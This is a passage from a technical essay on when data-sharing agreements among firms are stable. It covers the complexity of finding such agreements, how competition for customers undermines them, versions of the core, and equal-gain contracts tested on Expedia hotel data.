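This problem remains hard even if credits are easy to calculate exactly, only pairs of firms can block, and the allowed error shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of firms. A method that quickly reached any such accuracy would let us solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

### A pool of ten firms

None of these results shows that a particular pool of ten firms is hard to organise. With concave payoffs and convex costs, someone could check a proposed exchange by calculating, for each of the 1,023 coalitions, the largest gain that every member could get. At one second per coalition, this would take about 17 minutes.

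Finding the exchange takes more work. If each firm's utility can take ten values, the pivoting algorithm has about 26 billion candidate entries for ten firms. Limiting coalitions to at most three firms reduces this to about 125,000. A pool could therefore find an exchange that is stable against small coalitions and then check it against larger ones. If a larger coalition blocks it, the pool can add that coalition to the list and run the algorithm again. This may take many rounds, but simple methods can do much better in practice than in the worst case. For example, the peeling algorithm that Tang and colleagues propose for competing firms took under 0.015 seconds in every test.

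Thresholds and fixed costs are a more serious problem, even for ten firms. If firms can only share whole datasets, there are 90 yes-or-no decisions and about 10^27 possible tables, too many to try one by one.

A method that is fast in theory can also be slow in practice. Akrami and Chaudhury's formula allows up to 720 million credit estimates for ten firms, with a tolerance of 0.05 on payoffs of up to 1 and credits that change no faster than the share of data given. At one estimate per second, these would take 23 years. The actual number may be far smaller, but they report no running times. Their hardness construction for ten firms requires a tolerance below about 0.00013. Few firms could measure their payoffs that precisely, so the firms in a pool have little reason to look for an exchange that accurate.

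### Whether a coalition that is hard to find is a threat

Firms won't leave to join a blocking coalition that nobody can find. In Song and colleagues' construction for the checking problem, a blocking coalition must include every firm that stands for a condition and at least one firm for each variable, all agreeing on a precise pattern of trades. Real firms would be unlikely to find such a coalition by chance, let alone negotiate it. It therefore seems reasonable for a pool to concentrate on checking small groups. Ten firms form only 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

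However, the pool should not rely too much on its failure to find a blocking coalition. It has to rule out all of them, while the firms only need to find one, and they may know more than the pool does about what particular partners' data is worth to them.

This argument also doesn't help with finding a stable exchange, which remains PPAD-hard when only five-firm coalitions matter, or only pairs for fair exchange with complementary data. The pool may then be unable to find a stable exchange even though the firms can easily see who would do better by leaving each one it tries. Internet routing shows how instability can arise without anyone searching for coalitions. Kintali and colleagues describe earlier work showing that networks with conflicting preferences over routes may have no stable set of routes, which could explain the repeated route changes engineers have seen. Firms that accept the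 next better offer could keep changing partners in the same way.

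## Stability when better data takes customers from rivals

The stability results so far leave out competition for customers. When firms compete, a group that leaves an exchange cannot work out its gain from its own new table alone. It also has to predict how much data the remaining firms will share with one another.

In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020) give an example with two online retailers. Each consumer wants either good A or good B, depending on two traits. Consumers with neither trait or both want A, and consumers with exactly one want B. Retailer 1 can see only the first trait and retailer 2 only the second, so each offers its best guess. A consumer buys from a retailer that offers the right good, choosing at random if several do, and each sale earns the retailer 1.

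Suppose 55 per cent of consumers have neither trait, 25 per cent only the second, 14 per cent only the first and 6 per cent both. The expected profits per consumer are then:

| | Retailer 1 | Retailer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.415 | 0.525 |
| Full sharing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No sharing, with a giant competitor that knows both traits | 0.253 | 0.308 |
| Full sharing, with the same giant | 0.333 | 0.333 |

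When the two retailers have the market to themselves, full sharing hurts retailer 2 because it has to split the 25 per cent of consumers that only it used to serve correctly. When they also compete with the giant, retailer 2 has only half of those consumers before sharing. If both retailers offer them the right good, together they get two thirds. Sharing then benefits both retailers because the extra sales come from the giant, which is outside the arrangement.

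When rivals exchange data, groups can gain in the same way at the expense of the firms they leave out. Song and colleagues suspected in 2025 that stable exchanges would be unlikely under competition. Tang and colleagues have since shown that stability depends on how customers respond to accuracy. In their model, a firm's utility is its share of a fixed pool of customers.

### What the remaining firms do

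Suppose four firms each start with one unit of data, and market shares are proportional to the data each firm holds. In a full exchange, every firm has 25 per cent of the market. Two firms then leave and share their data only with each other, so they hold two units each. If the other two stop sharing, they hold one unit each, and each leaver gets 2/(2 + 2 + 1 + 1), or 33 per cent. If the other two keep sharing with each other, all four firms hold two units and the leavers still have 25 per cent, so leaving increases their share only if the other two stop sharing.

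Cooperative game theory has several standard assumptions about this, and each produces its own version of the core. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024) set out these assumptions side by side in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*.

| Version of the core | What the remaining firms do | What this means for rivals' data | Share of each leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha and beta | Whatever hurts the leavers most | They share everything with one another | 25% |
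| Delta | Stay together and maximise their joint payoff | They share everything with one another | 25% |
| Gamma | Each does what is best for itself | They share nothing | 33% |

In the alpha-core the leavers move first, and in the beta-core the remaining firms do. The order makes no difference here, because full sharing among the remaining firms hurts the leavers most, whatever the leavers do. Under the gamma assumption nobody shares, since a firm that gives data to a rival only loses customers.

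Tang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the outsiders share all their data with each other. A coalition blocks an exchange only if every member would gain market share even then.

If a group of firms gains by breaking away even when outsiders respond in the most harmful way, it also gains under any milder assumption about their response. So if Tang and colleagues prove that no exchange is stable in some market, that also holds under the milder assumptions. A proof that a stable exchange exists is weaker, because the exchange may be stable only when firms expect the most harmful response. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a general version of this result, that the gamma-core lies inside the beta-core and the beta-core inside the alpha-core. This version covers only games in which the outsiders always have exactly one equilibrium response.

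The gamma-core comes from environmental economics, where it was the cautious choice. *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) gives an example in which three countries each gain from production and suffer from everyone's pollution. Each gets 1/3 if all three cooperate and 0 if none do. If country 3 leaves while the other two keep cooperating, it gets 3/8, because it benefits from their restraint. Country 3 therefore gains from leaving only if the others stay together. Chander argues that the other two would split up, because this would lead back to an agreement among all three, which is worth more to them than the 1/8 each gets as a pair.

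When better data takes customers from rivals, the effect has the opposite sign. Cooperation among the remaining firms hurts those that leave, so a cautious group considering leaving should expect the others to stay together. Chander makes the same point about negative externalities in general.

Worst-case assumptions can be far-fetched. In the pollution example, the remaining country would have to pollute without limit, doing itself great harm. Full sharing is a more believable threat, since the two remaining firms in the four-firm example raise their own shares from 17 to 25 per cent by pooling all their data. But remaining firms would not always choose it. If three of ten such firms leave, the other seven get 12.1 per cent each by pooling all their data, but six of them could get 13.0 per cent each by excluding the seventh.

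Between these extremes, *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lets a group assign a probability to every way the outsiders might regroup. Seven outsiders can regroup in 877 ways, so a real group may manage only a rough guess. The paper gives conditions on these beliefs under which the core is non-empty, but only for games in which all the players produce more together than in separate groups, which firms dividing a fixed number of customers cannot do.

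Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, assume that partners abandoned by a deviating group end up alone, while groups that lost nobody stay as they were. This assumption seems closest to what firms would expect in the first weeks after a break-up. Bonifacio and colleagues also show that many existence results carry over from settings without externalities if players care about their own group first and consider other groups only to break ties. Rivals' preferences don't meet this condition, because a competitor's improvement can cost a firm as much as its own partnership brings in.

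A formal argument also supports the pessimistic rule. Bloch and van den Nouweland prove in *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games* that it is the only rule that guarantees superadditivity, meaning that two groups can always get at least as much by merging as they get by staying apart.

### When the most accurate firms take every customer

Tang and colleagues call a market fully rational if every customer goes to the most accurate firm. Firms that tie for first place split the market equally, and the others get nothing. A core-stable exchange always exists even under this competition, which is the fiercest possible. This holds for any continuous accuracy functions that never decrease with more data, even if the functions differ between firms.

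Suppose again that each firm has one unit of data and that accuracy rises with the amount held. With three firms, a full exchange gives each a third of the market. Firms 1 and 2 can do better by exchanging data only with each other. Each then holds two units to firm 3's one and gets half the market.

Firm 3 cannot break up this pair. To win firm 1 over, firm 3 would have to offer it more than half the market. Firm 1 gets more than half only if it alone is the most accurate, and then firm 3 has no customers and no reason to make the offer. If firms 1 and 3 tie, firm 1 gets half, which it already has.

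The general proof looks for the best such club:

1. List the candidate groups. In a candidate group, all members can reach the same accuracy by trading among themselves, and the outsiders cannot exceed that accuracy even by pooling all their data. Every blocking coalition must be on this list, because a firm below first place gets nothing.
2. For each candidate, find the highest accuracy that all its members can reach together, and the market share each would then get.
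3. Choose the candidate with the highest share per member. If several are equal, take the largest.
4. Let this group trade as in step 2, and let the outsiders share everything with one another.

Suppose some coalition blocked the result. If it included a member of the chosen club, that member would be in a group with a higher share per member, and step 3 would have picked that group instead. If it included only outsiders, it would have to be at least as accurate as the club, but it cannot be more accurate by the definition of a candidate. If the two are equally accurate, they can be combined into a larger candidate whose members get at least as high a share, and step 3 would have picked the combination.

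With ten equal firms, the club has six members. By pooling their data, they hold six units each, while the other four firms can reach only four units each, so the six take the whole market and get a sixth each. If the firms split into two groups of five, the groups would tie and every firm would get a tenth. If one firm starts with better data than all the others could pool together, it forms the club alone and shares its data with nobody.

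A stable outcome can still be a bad one here. Customers get models trained on six datasets when ten were available at no cost, and four firms lose all their business. Full exchange was always stable in the earlier baseline without competition, but here any six of the ten equal firms would leave it.

The theorem also depends on the worst-case assumption. Under the gamma assumption, the three-firm market has no stable exchange, because firm 3 would block the club and any pair would still block an equal three-way split. If firm 3 announced that it was leaving, firms 1 and 2 would stop sharing, and each firm would get a third of the market. This prediction is strange, since firm 3 was not in the club and has nothing to leave. If groups that lose no member carry on as before, as Bonifacio and colleagues assume, the club is stable again, provided that a coalition blocks only when every member strictly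 gains.

### When customers respond gradually

Most firms keep some customers even if a competitor's product is slightly better, because of habit, brand or price. Tang and colleagues call such a market partially rational. In their model, a firm's market share is g(P) divided by the sum of g(P) over all firms, where P is a firm's accuracy and g is an increasing function. Such a market may have no stable exchange, even if all the firms are identical.

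A short calculation, not in Tang and colleagues' paper, proves this for three firms. Each firm starts with one unit of data, and its market share is proportional to the data it holds, including its own. After any exchange, the firms can be ranked by market share.

- If the second-largest share is below 40 per cent, the two smaller firms leave and swap everything. They hold two units each against the largest firm's one, so each gets 2/5, or 40 per cent. Both gain.
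- If the second-largest share is at least 40 per cent, so is the largest, and the smallest firm has at most 20 per cent. The smallest firm then gives all its data to the second firm and asks for nothing in return. They hold one and two units, and the largest firm is left with one. The smallest firm gets 25 per cent and the second firm 50 per cent. This is a gain for the second firm too, because its share can never have been more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

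One of these two cases always applies, so every exchange has a blocking coalition.

A firm can gain by giving its data away and receiving nothing if its new partner then stops supplying a larger rival. Suppose firms 1 and 2 start in a club, and firm 3 gives its data to firm 2, which stops supplying firm 1. The holdings of firms 1, 2 and 3 go from 2, 2 and 1 to 1, 2 and 1. Firm 3 has no more data, but firm 1 has lost half of its data, and some of its customers go to firm 3. The new arrangement does not last either. Firms 1 and 3 now have 25 per cent of customers each and would rather swap data with each other, which gives them 40 per cent each and leaves firm 2 with 20.

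Every blocking coalition in this argument is a pair, which leaves one outsider with nobody to share data with. The core is therefore empty under the worst-case, gamma and other assumptions about how outsiders behave.

*Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) cites a 1999 proof by Zhao that the alpha- and beta-cores of oligopoly markets are non-empty. In an ordinary oligopoly, producers who all cooperate can restrict output and increase their total profit, which gives them extra gains to divide. Here, by contrast, the total is always 100 per cent of the customers, however much data the firms share, so a full agreement creates no extra gains to keep everyone in.

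### How far from stable

Tang and colleagues also measure how large the incentive to leave is. They use an approximate core in which a coalition blocks only if every member multiplies its market share by more than a factor β. For n identical firms, they prove that a stable exchange in this weaker sense exists exactly when β is at least

β* = the largest value, over all group sizes k, of n × g(k − 1) / [(n − k) × g(n − k − 1) + k × g(k − 1)],

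where the first term in the square brackets is zero when k = n.

The formula compares a firm's share under full exchange with its share if it leaves with k − 1 others. Each leaver then receives data from k − 1 partners and each firm that stays receives data from n − k − 1, so a leaver's share changes from 1/n to g(k − 1) divided by the expression in square brackets. No other exchange does better than full exchange by this measure, because the firms with the smallest shares in an uneven exchange have at least as much to gain by leaving as firms in a full exchange do.

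In this version of the model, a firm's accuracy depends only on data from other firms. With three firms, the threshold is then 1.5. Two firms leave, the third has no data and no customers, and the leavers' shares rise from a third to a half. This exaggerates the incentive, since a real firm can use its own records. If one unit of own data counts as much as a unit from a partner, the leavers go from 33 to 40 per cent, a factor of 1.2. The difference disappears as the number of firms grows. These are the values when market share is proportional to data:

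| Number of firms | Gain from leaving full exchange, own data left out | Gain with own data counted | Firms that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.207 | 7 |
| Very many | 1.207 | 1.207 | About 71% |

The limit is (√2 + 1)/2. It rises to 4/3 if market share is proportional to the square of the data, and it keeps rising as customers become more sensitive to accuracy.

This last result is surprising because an exactly stable exchange exists when the most accurate firm takes the whole market, and a market with extremely sensitive customers is very similar. The results differ because a group in the second market can still divide its customers unevenly. Suppose market share is proportional to the tenth power of the data a firm holds, and firms 1 and 2 have formed a club. Each has almost exactly half the market, and firm 3 has 0.05 per cent. Firm 3 now offers firm 1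 all its data in return for 87 per cent of firm 1's. Both would gain from this exchange, since firm 1 would hold 2 units of data and have two thirds of the market, while firm 3 would hold about 1.87 units and have one third.

In the fully rational market, firm 3 would gain nothing from this offer, because a firm that is even slightly behind in accuracy gets no customers. Partners there can share the market only if they are equally accurate, and then they must split it equally. The existence theorem therefore depends on customers noticing every difference in accuracy, however small. No real market is like that, so the non-existence result is more relevant to firms considering a data pool.

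How much this instability matters in practice depends on how much shared data improves accuracy. Suppose market share is proportional to accuracy, and a firm's accuracy is 0.80 with only its own data and 0.83 with one partner's data added. If two of three firms left a full exchange and shared data only with each other, each would raise its market share from 33.3 to 33.7 per cent. That gain may not cover the cost of negotiating a new agreement, so a pool could survive for years even though it is not strictly stable.

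Stability can also return if better predictions create sales. Colin-Mourre and colleagues define profit as market share times precision. Suppose precision is 0.6 with one dataset, 0.8 with two and 0.9 with three. Full exchange gives each of three firms a profit of 0.3, while two firms that left would get 0.29 each, so nobody leaves. If precision with two datasets were 0.85, the pair would get 0.314 each and would leave. A third partner therefore has to add enough to everyone's sales to make up for the customers it takes. Where such gains exist, rivals can build contracts on them.

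*MarS-FL* (2021), a framework for competitors considering federated learning, uses a much looser standard. It defines a market as stable if no firm's share falls by more than a chosen amount, δ, when the firms join. Full exchange among three identical firms meets this standard even with δ = 0, because each has a third of the market before and after. A firm can use this test to check whether joining is safe, but not whether two of the members would rather leave together.

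### Splitting revenue equally

An equal split keeps a club together in the fully rational market, so Tang and colleagues ask what happens if firms in an ordinary market agree to one. Each coalition adds up its members' market-share revenue and divides it equally. Song and colleagues had suggested that rules of this general kind might help. Under this rule, a stable arrangement always exists, whatever the accuracy functions.

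The method finds a stable grouping by forming one group at a time. From all the firms, it picks the group whose members would each get the most if they shared all their data and the outsiders pooled theirs against them. It then repeats this with the remaining firms. No group would break away, because the member of it that the method placed first would not gain. When the method placed that member, all the others in the breakaway group were still available, so it could have chosen the breakaway group. The group it chose gives that member at least as much.

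When three firms each hold one unit of data, two that share with each other can each get 40 per cent of the market. Each firm would get a third if all three shared, and a firm alone can count on only 20 per cent. The method therefore groups two firms and leaves out the third. With ten firms, it again divides them, into a group of seven whose members each get about 12 per cent of the market and a group of three whose members each get about 5 per cent.

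The theorem requires breakaway groups to split their revenue equally too. Otherwise, firm 3 would break up the pair by joining firm 1. Together they could earn 80 per cent of the market, with 50 going to firm 1 and 30 to firm 3, so both would be better off than with 40 and 20. If groups can divide revenue however they like, no arrangement is stable. Each of the three pairs can earn 80 per cent, so keeping every pair from leaving would require the firms' shares to add up to at least 120 per cent, when only 100 per cent is available.

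Letting rivals pay one another therefore does not stabilise the market, although payments could do so in the earlier three-firm example with sharing costs. A ban on offering a partner more than an equal share does stabilise it, provided the ban binds firms that have just quit the agreement. The members' own contract could hardly bind those firms. A regulator or a platform that every firm needs might be able to enforce the ban, if competition law allowed rivals to pool their revenue at all.

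Equal splitting can also prevent useful trades. Suppose firm A holds four units of data and firms B and C hold one each. Alone, A gets at least half the market, even if B and C pool their data. If A and B shared data, they would together get 91 per cent, but A's half of that would be 45 per cent. A therefore shares with nobody, although a different division would have made both A and B better off.

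### Finding the club

The existence proof for fully rational markets identifies which club to look for, but finding it can be hard. Tang and colleagues prove that the optimisation in step 3 is APX-hard, so unless P equals NP, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case. They prove this by converting the vertex-cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, into this optimisation. The result applies only to this way of finding a stable exchange, and there could be easier ones.

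Their practical alternative is a peeling algorithm. It starts with all the firms sharing everything and checks whether the least accurate member of the group would beat the best group that the outsiders could form. If so, it records the group. Either way, it then removes the least accurate member and tests the remaining firms in the same way, until none are left. It returns the smallest group it recorded. With ten equal firms, groups of ten, nine, eight, seven and six all pass, but a group of five only ties with the other five, and the algorithm returns the group of six.

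The algorithm can test each group quickly because a similar peeling procedure finds the outsiders' best group exactly. But it considers only one group of each size, so it may miss a good group.

Tang and colleagues tested the algorithm on their Californian housing simulation, with four firms in each of the three feature groups, and it found a stable exchange in all 30 cases. When they replaced the weights estimated from the data with random numbers between 0.1 and 1, it succeeded in 89 per cent of 200 cases. The theorem guarantees that a stable exchange existed in the other 11 per cent too, so the algorithm missed it by picking the wrong club. Thirty cases are too few to show that failures are rare with realistic weights, because an algorithm that failed 5 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 30 about one time in five.

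In this simulation, the scarcest kind of data determines a model's accuracy, so a club can also win by holding all the data of one kind. With equal weights, six firms can take the whole market if they include all four that hold locations and one from each of the other groups. Their models are mediocre because they have only a quarter of the incomes, but the six firms outside the club have no location data, so their models have zero accuracy.

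These success rates apply only to markets in which the most accurate firms take every customer. For markets in which customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy, Tang and colleagues used the housing data to measure how much a group of firms could gain by leaving a full exchange among the twelve firms. As in the theory, the gain grew as customers became more sensitive to accuracy.

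## Contracts that make sharing pay between rivals

If rivals can only divide a fixed number of customers, no data contract leaves all of them better off. To benefit them all, a contract has to raise their combined profit. It could do this by letting them sell to people who would otherwise have bought nothing, take sales from firms outside the contract, or compete less fiercely.

A contract here is an exchange table that the firms agree to carry out. Even when a contract among three or more firms benefits every member, two of them may still do better by leaving together.

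### Competing in price or quantity

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) uses taxi companies as its main example. A company with more trip records schedules its drivers better, so each kilometre costs it less. With n records, the cost per kilometre is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfect model. The exponent β is 1 for problems like estimating an average delay and ½ under the textbook error bounds for classifiers. A lower β means a harder task, where extra records keep helping for longer.

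The model works much the same way if data improves the service instead of cutting its cost. If better scheduling makes a ride worth 10 per cent more to the customer, the company in effect supplies 1.1 rides for the cost of one.

The companies compete in one of two ways. They either choose how much to supply and let fares adjust, or set fares directly, which is usually fiercer. A number s measures how similar their services are, from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for interchangeable ones. When companies choose quantities, a company gains from a full swap of data if

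(2 − s) × (its own cost saving) > s × (its cost advantage before the swap).

When they set fares, 2 − s − s² replaces 2 − s. The company with less data has no cost advantage to lose, so the decision rests with the larger one. It agrees only if the smaller company holds a large enough share of their combined records:

| Smallest share that the smaller company must hold | Fairly different services (s = 0.5) | Close substitutes (s = 0.9) |
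|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition, easier task (β = 1) | 33% | 40% |
| Quantity competition, harder task (β = ½) | 31% | 39% |
| Price competition, easier task (β = 1) | 35% | 47% |
| Price competition, harder task (β = ½) | 32% | 46% |

A company with 37 per cent of the records would find a willing partner in every case in the first column and in none in the second. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that harder tasks and less similar products both favour sharing, but in these examples product similarity matters far more than task difficulty.

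When a full swap fails, a partial one may still work. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that two companies competing on quantity settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the exchange that maximises the product of their gains. The smaller company then gives all its data and the larger one holds some back. If they have 100,000 and 200,000 trip records, with s = 0.9 and β = 1, the larger company gives about 29,000 records in return for 100,000. If it had a million records, it would give only about 1,200. These approximations hold when the savings from data are small relative to the profit margin.

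All these gains depend on customers spending more when costs fall. Suppose two taxi companies with interchangeable services have costs of 0.48 and 0.50 per kilometre, and sharing lowers both to 0.39. If lower fares lead people to spend more on taxis, profits rise from 0.032 and 0.026 to 0.041 each. In an appendix, Tsoy and Konstantinov instead assume that customers spend a fixed total on taxis. If that total is 1, the companies' profits are 0.26 and 0.24 before sharing and 0.25 each afterwards. People travel further for the same money, but the companies' combined revenue stays at 1. With fixed spending, sharing never raises the profit of the company with more data, however much it lowers costs.

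For more than two firms, Tsoy and Konstantinov divide the market into groups whose members share all their data with each other and none with outsiders. They prove that the alpha-core always contains such a division, with some number of the largest firms in one group and the rest in another. This result is more encouraging than those on pure market share, but it assumes that firms in a breakaway group can only share all their data with each other, which rules out one-way gifts and uneven swaps.

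Under the alpha-core, empty threats can also hold groups together, as Tsoy and Konstantinov point out. Suppose the largest of three firms has far more data than the second, which has far more than the third. The largest firm would rather share with nobody, yet its pairing with the second is in the alpha-core. The largest firm stays because the other two might pool their data if it left, even though the second firm would lose by pooling with the third.

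The simulations therefore use a bargaining game in which firms propose groups in turn, starting with the largest. The average group was smaller when products were more similar or the learning task was easier, as in the two-firm case.

### The equal-gain contract

Colin-Mourre and colleagues define profit as market share times precision. They look for contracts under which every firm's profit grows by the same percentage, which happens exactly when every firm's precision grows by the same percentage.

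If P(n) is the precision that n records give, n_L is the largest firm's dataset and R is the total held by the others, firm i ends up with N_i records, where

P(N_i) = P(n_i) × P(n_L + t × R) / P(n_L).

The number t runs from 0, where nobody shares, to 1, where the largest firm receives everything. Every firm's profit rises with t, so the best contract of this kind has t = 1. Firms need to know the precision curve and the size of each dataset to apply it. They don't have to agree on how strongly customers react to quality or how attractive outside competitors are, because neither appears in the formula.

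For example, suppose P(x) = x/(x + 1), firm 1 has three units of data and firm 2 has one. Market share is proportional to precision, so customer sensitivity r is 1.

| | Data held | Precision | Market share | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | 3 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.50 | 60% and 40% | 0.450 and 0.200 |
| **Equal-gain contract** | 4 and 1.14 | 0.80 and 0.53 | 60% and 40% | 0.480 and 0.213 |
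| **Full exchange** | 4 and 4 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 50% and 50% | 0.400 and 0.400 |

Firm 2 gives firm 1 all its data and receives less than 5 per cent of firm 1's data in return. Both firms' profits rise by 6.7 per cent. Firm 1 would lose money if the two firms exchanged all their data.

The market shares in the example stay at 60 and 40 per cent because the contract raises both precisions in the same proportion. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that relative market shares stay constant for any number of firms. If some customers go to firms outside the contract, all the members also win customers from those firms.

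The contract is Pareto optimal, meaning no other exchange makes one firm better off without making another worse off. Colin-Mourre and colleagues show that a contract is Pareto optimal exactly when at least one firm receives all the data. If no firm has everything, raising every firm's precision by the same percentage until one does benefits them all. Once a firm has everything, no change can give it more data, so it could gain only if its rivals got worse models, and then at least one of them would lose.

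Many other contracts, including full exchange, are also Pareto optimal. The equal-gain contract favours the larger firm in absolute terms, since firm 1 gains 0.030 in the example and firm 2 gains 0.013. A small firm with any bargaining power might well hold out for more.

### Declaring less data

The contract depends on how much data each firm declares. A trusted pool collects the declared data and sends each firm an allotment, which the firm can add to any records it kept hidden. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that if the precision curve is concave, no firm gains by declaring less than it has, whatever the others declare.

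Suppose firm 1 has three units but declares two. It still receives firm 2's whole dataset and reaches a precision of 0.80. But based on the declared amount, its precision appears to rise from 0.67 to 0.75, a gain of 12.5 per cent, so the pool gives firm 2 enough data for the same percentage gain. The extra data makes firm 2 a stronger rival and lowers firm 1's profit from 0.480 to 0.470. If firm 2 declares half a unit instead of one, it gets 0.03 units back instead of 0.14, and its profit falls from 0.213 to 0.200.

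The proof treats data as divisible. Rounding to whole records can let a firm gain slightly by lying, but on this precision curve the gain is at most 0.06 per cent if every firm has at least 100 records and r = 1. The result does not cover firms that declare more data than they have. Colin-Mourre and colleagues rely on the pool to prevent this by collecting the records, which works only if the pool can detect invented ones.

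### The Expedia study

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on hotel searches from Expedia. They drew 500,000 records at random and kept the roughly 41,000 in which the customer booked. Expedia had sorted hotels into 100 groups by features such as price and star rating. The researchers predicted which group each customer would choose using a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

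They counted a prediction as a sale if the customer's choice was among the model's top one, three or five guesses. They measured precision for each cutoff at 20 dataset sizes between 100 and 20,000 records. They then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms, each with 60, 75 or 90 per cent as much data as the next larger one, and calculated the firms' profits.

The contract raised profits by 8 to 68 per cent. The gain was smallest with two firms of very unequal size and the easiest task, and largest with many similar firms and the hardest task.

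The gain rose with the number of firms, partly because of the design, as Colin-Mourre and colleagues say. The total stayed at 20,000 records, so adding firms left each with fewer records to start with. With no outside competitors, every firm's percentage gain equals the percentage growth in the largest firm's precision. The larger of two very unequal firms starts with 12,500 records, and the largest of ten similar firms starts with about 3,100. Receiving all 20,000 helps the firm with 3,100 much more.

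The precision curves were not quite concave, so the proof against under-declaring does not strictly apply. The slope fell between neighbouring measurements in only 67 to 83 per cent of cases, though it fell in every case over windows three times as wide. Colin-Mourre and colleagues attribute most of the unevenness to changes in the random forest's settings from one size to the next.

They also searched for cases where a firm could profit by lying. A single firm that under-declared its records gained at most 0.04 per cent. When two firms did so at once, one of them gained up to 1.4 per cent. Both maxima occurred with ten very unequal firms and the easiest task. Gains this small would hardly justify the risk of getting caught, at least when firms can only hide records, not falsify them.

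### Would a group leave the contract?

Every firm does better under the equal-gain contract than with no sharing, but Colin-Mourre and colleagues do not test whether a group of firms could do even better by leaving. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, test this for the precision curve x/(x + 1).

Start with three firms that have one unit of data each. Because they are identical, the equal-gain contract is a full exchange.

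| Profit per firm | Customer sensitivity r = 1 | Customer sensitivity r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Full exchange | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Each of two firms that leave together | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| The firm left behind | 0.136 | 0.110 |

At r = 1, no pair of firms leaves the contract. An uneven swap would not help, because the partner with less data would get at most 0.242. No other exchange among all three firms gives each of them more than 0.25 either, so the contract is core-stable. It stops being stable at about r = 1.41, and at r = 2 any two firms gain by leaving.

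At r = 2, no exchange is stable, so switching to a different contract does not help. After any exchange, if the firm with the second-highest profit earns less than 0.260, it and the lowest-earning firm leave and swap all their data. If it earns at least 0.260, the lowest-earning firm can offer a full dataset in return for part of the other's, and some such offer always makes both better off. For example, if firms 1 and 2 have all the data and firm 3 has received half a unit, their profits are 0.284, 0.284 and 0.145. Firms 2 and 3 can then leave, with firm 3 giving all its data and firm 2 giving 30 per cent, and earn 0.292 and 0.178.

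The contract can fail even at r = 1 when firms are unequal. Suppose the largest firm has three units and two small firms have one each.

| Profit | Largest firm | Each small firm |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.321 | 0.143 |
| Equal-gain contract | 0.357 | 0.159 |
| The small firms leave and share with each other | 0.270 | 0.213 |

The contract gives each small firm a quarter of a unit of extra data. If both leave, each gets a full unit from the other, and the largest firm loses access to their data. The contract defines gains relative to no sharing, but the small firms' real alternative is to share with each other.

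Using that alternative as the starting point for equal gains does not help, because the largest firm would then get 0.300 and each small firm 0.237, and the largest could leave with one small firm for 0.305 each. The equal-gain contract therefore seems best suited to two firms, where these breakaways cannot arise, or to several firms of similar size whose customers are not very sensitive to quality.

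### New sales or the same sales

Whether a contract like this survives depends heavily on what customers do when a firm fails to satisfy them. In the model of Colin-Mourre and colleagues, a customer visits only one firm and buys nothing if its offer is unsuitable. Better predictions therefore increase total sales. In the three-firm example, 50 per cent of customers buy when no firm shares data and 75 per cent when all of them do.

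Suppose instead that some disappointed customers try again, choosing a firm in the same way as before. At r = 1, an otherwise stable contract becomes unstable once more than 22 per cent of disappointed customers try again, because two of the three firms would then leave the full exchange. If all disappointed customers kept trying until they bought something, total sales would be fixed, and each firm in a pair that left would get 39 per cent of them, compared with 33 per cent under full exchange.

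The Expedia study does not establish how many sales sharing would create. Every customer in its sample booked a hotel, including those it counts as lost sales because of a wrong prediction. Many people who see unsuitable hotels on one site probably search again or look on another. If so, the calculated gains of 8 to 68 per cent overstate what rival booking sites would earn by sharing data with one another.

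To find out whether sharing would pay, firms would need to know how many people leave the market after a poor recommendation and how many buy elsewhere. Sharing is more likely to pay where recommendations lead to unplanned purchases, as with films or advertisements, than where nearly everyone buys from someone, as with car insurance.

### Small firms against a dominant one

Extra sales can also come from a competitor outside the contract. In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's two-retailer example, each retailer sees one of a consumer's two traits, and the consumer shares are left as variables. With the illustrative shares used earlier, Retailers 1 and 2 earn 0.415 and 0.525 per consumer without sharing. Retailer 2 refuses full sharing because its earnings would fall to 0.5.

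Together the two retailers already sell to 94 per cent of consumers. New sales can come only from the other 6 per cent, who have both traits and whom neither retailer serves correctly. A trusted intermediary could reveal just these consumers to both retailers, which would raise the retailers' profits to 0.445 and 0.555.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also give a general scheme that does not require knowing which consumers the retailers miss. If neither retailer earns more than one half alone, the intermediary shares everything. Otherwise, it always tells the more profitable retailer which good to offer, and tells the other only some of the time. In the example, retailer 1 would be told the right good for 84 per cent of consumers and use its own best guess for the rest. Retailer 2 would keep its 0.525 and retailer 1 would rise to 0.475. Both schemes raise total sales to the maximum of 1.

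When a giant that knows every consumer's taste also competes, the two retailers reach their combined maximum of two thirds of sales only if both always offer the right good. The cutoff for full sharing falls from one half to one third because three firms now split each consumer. In the example, both retailers start below one third, so full sharing is best for them. If one started above one third, the best scheme would give that retailer all the data and the other less.

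Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that if the retailers' combined data identifies every consumer's taste, sharing that is profitable without the giant competitor remains profitable when it arrives. If the combined data leaves some doubt about tastes, the giant's arrival can make profitable sharing unprofitable, so stronger outside competition does not always encourage sharing.

Doubt matters because two well-informed retailers may make the same offer. Suppose their combined data shows that 80 per cent of a group want good A and 20 per cent want good B. Both retailers offer A, since each can sell to 40 per cent of the group that way and only 20 per cent by offering B. Nobody serves the customers who want B. The retailers would sell more in total if one of them switched to B, but neither wants to switch because it would sell less itself.

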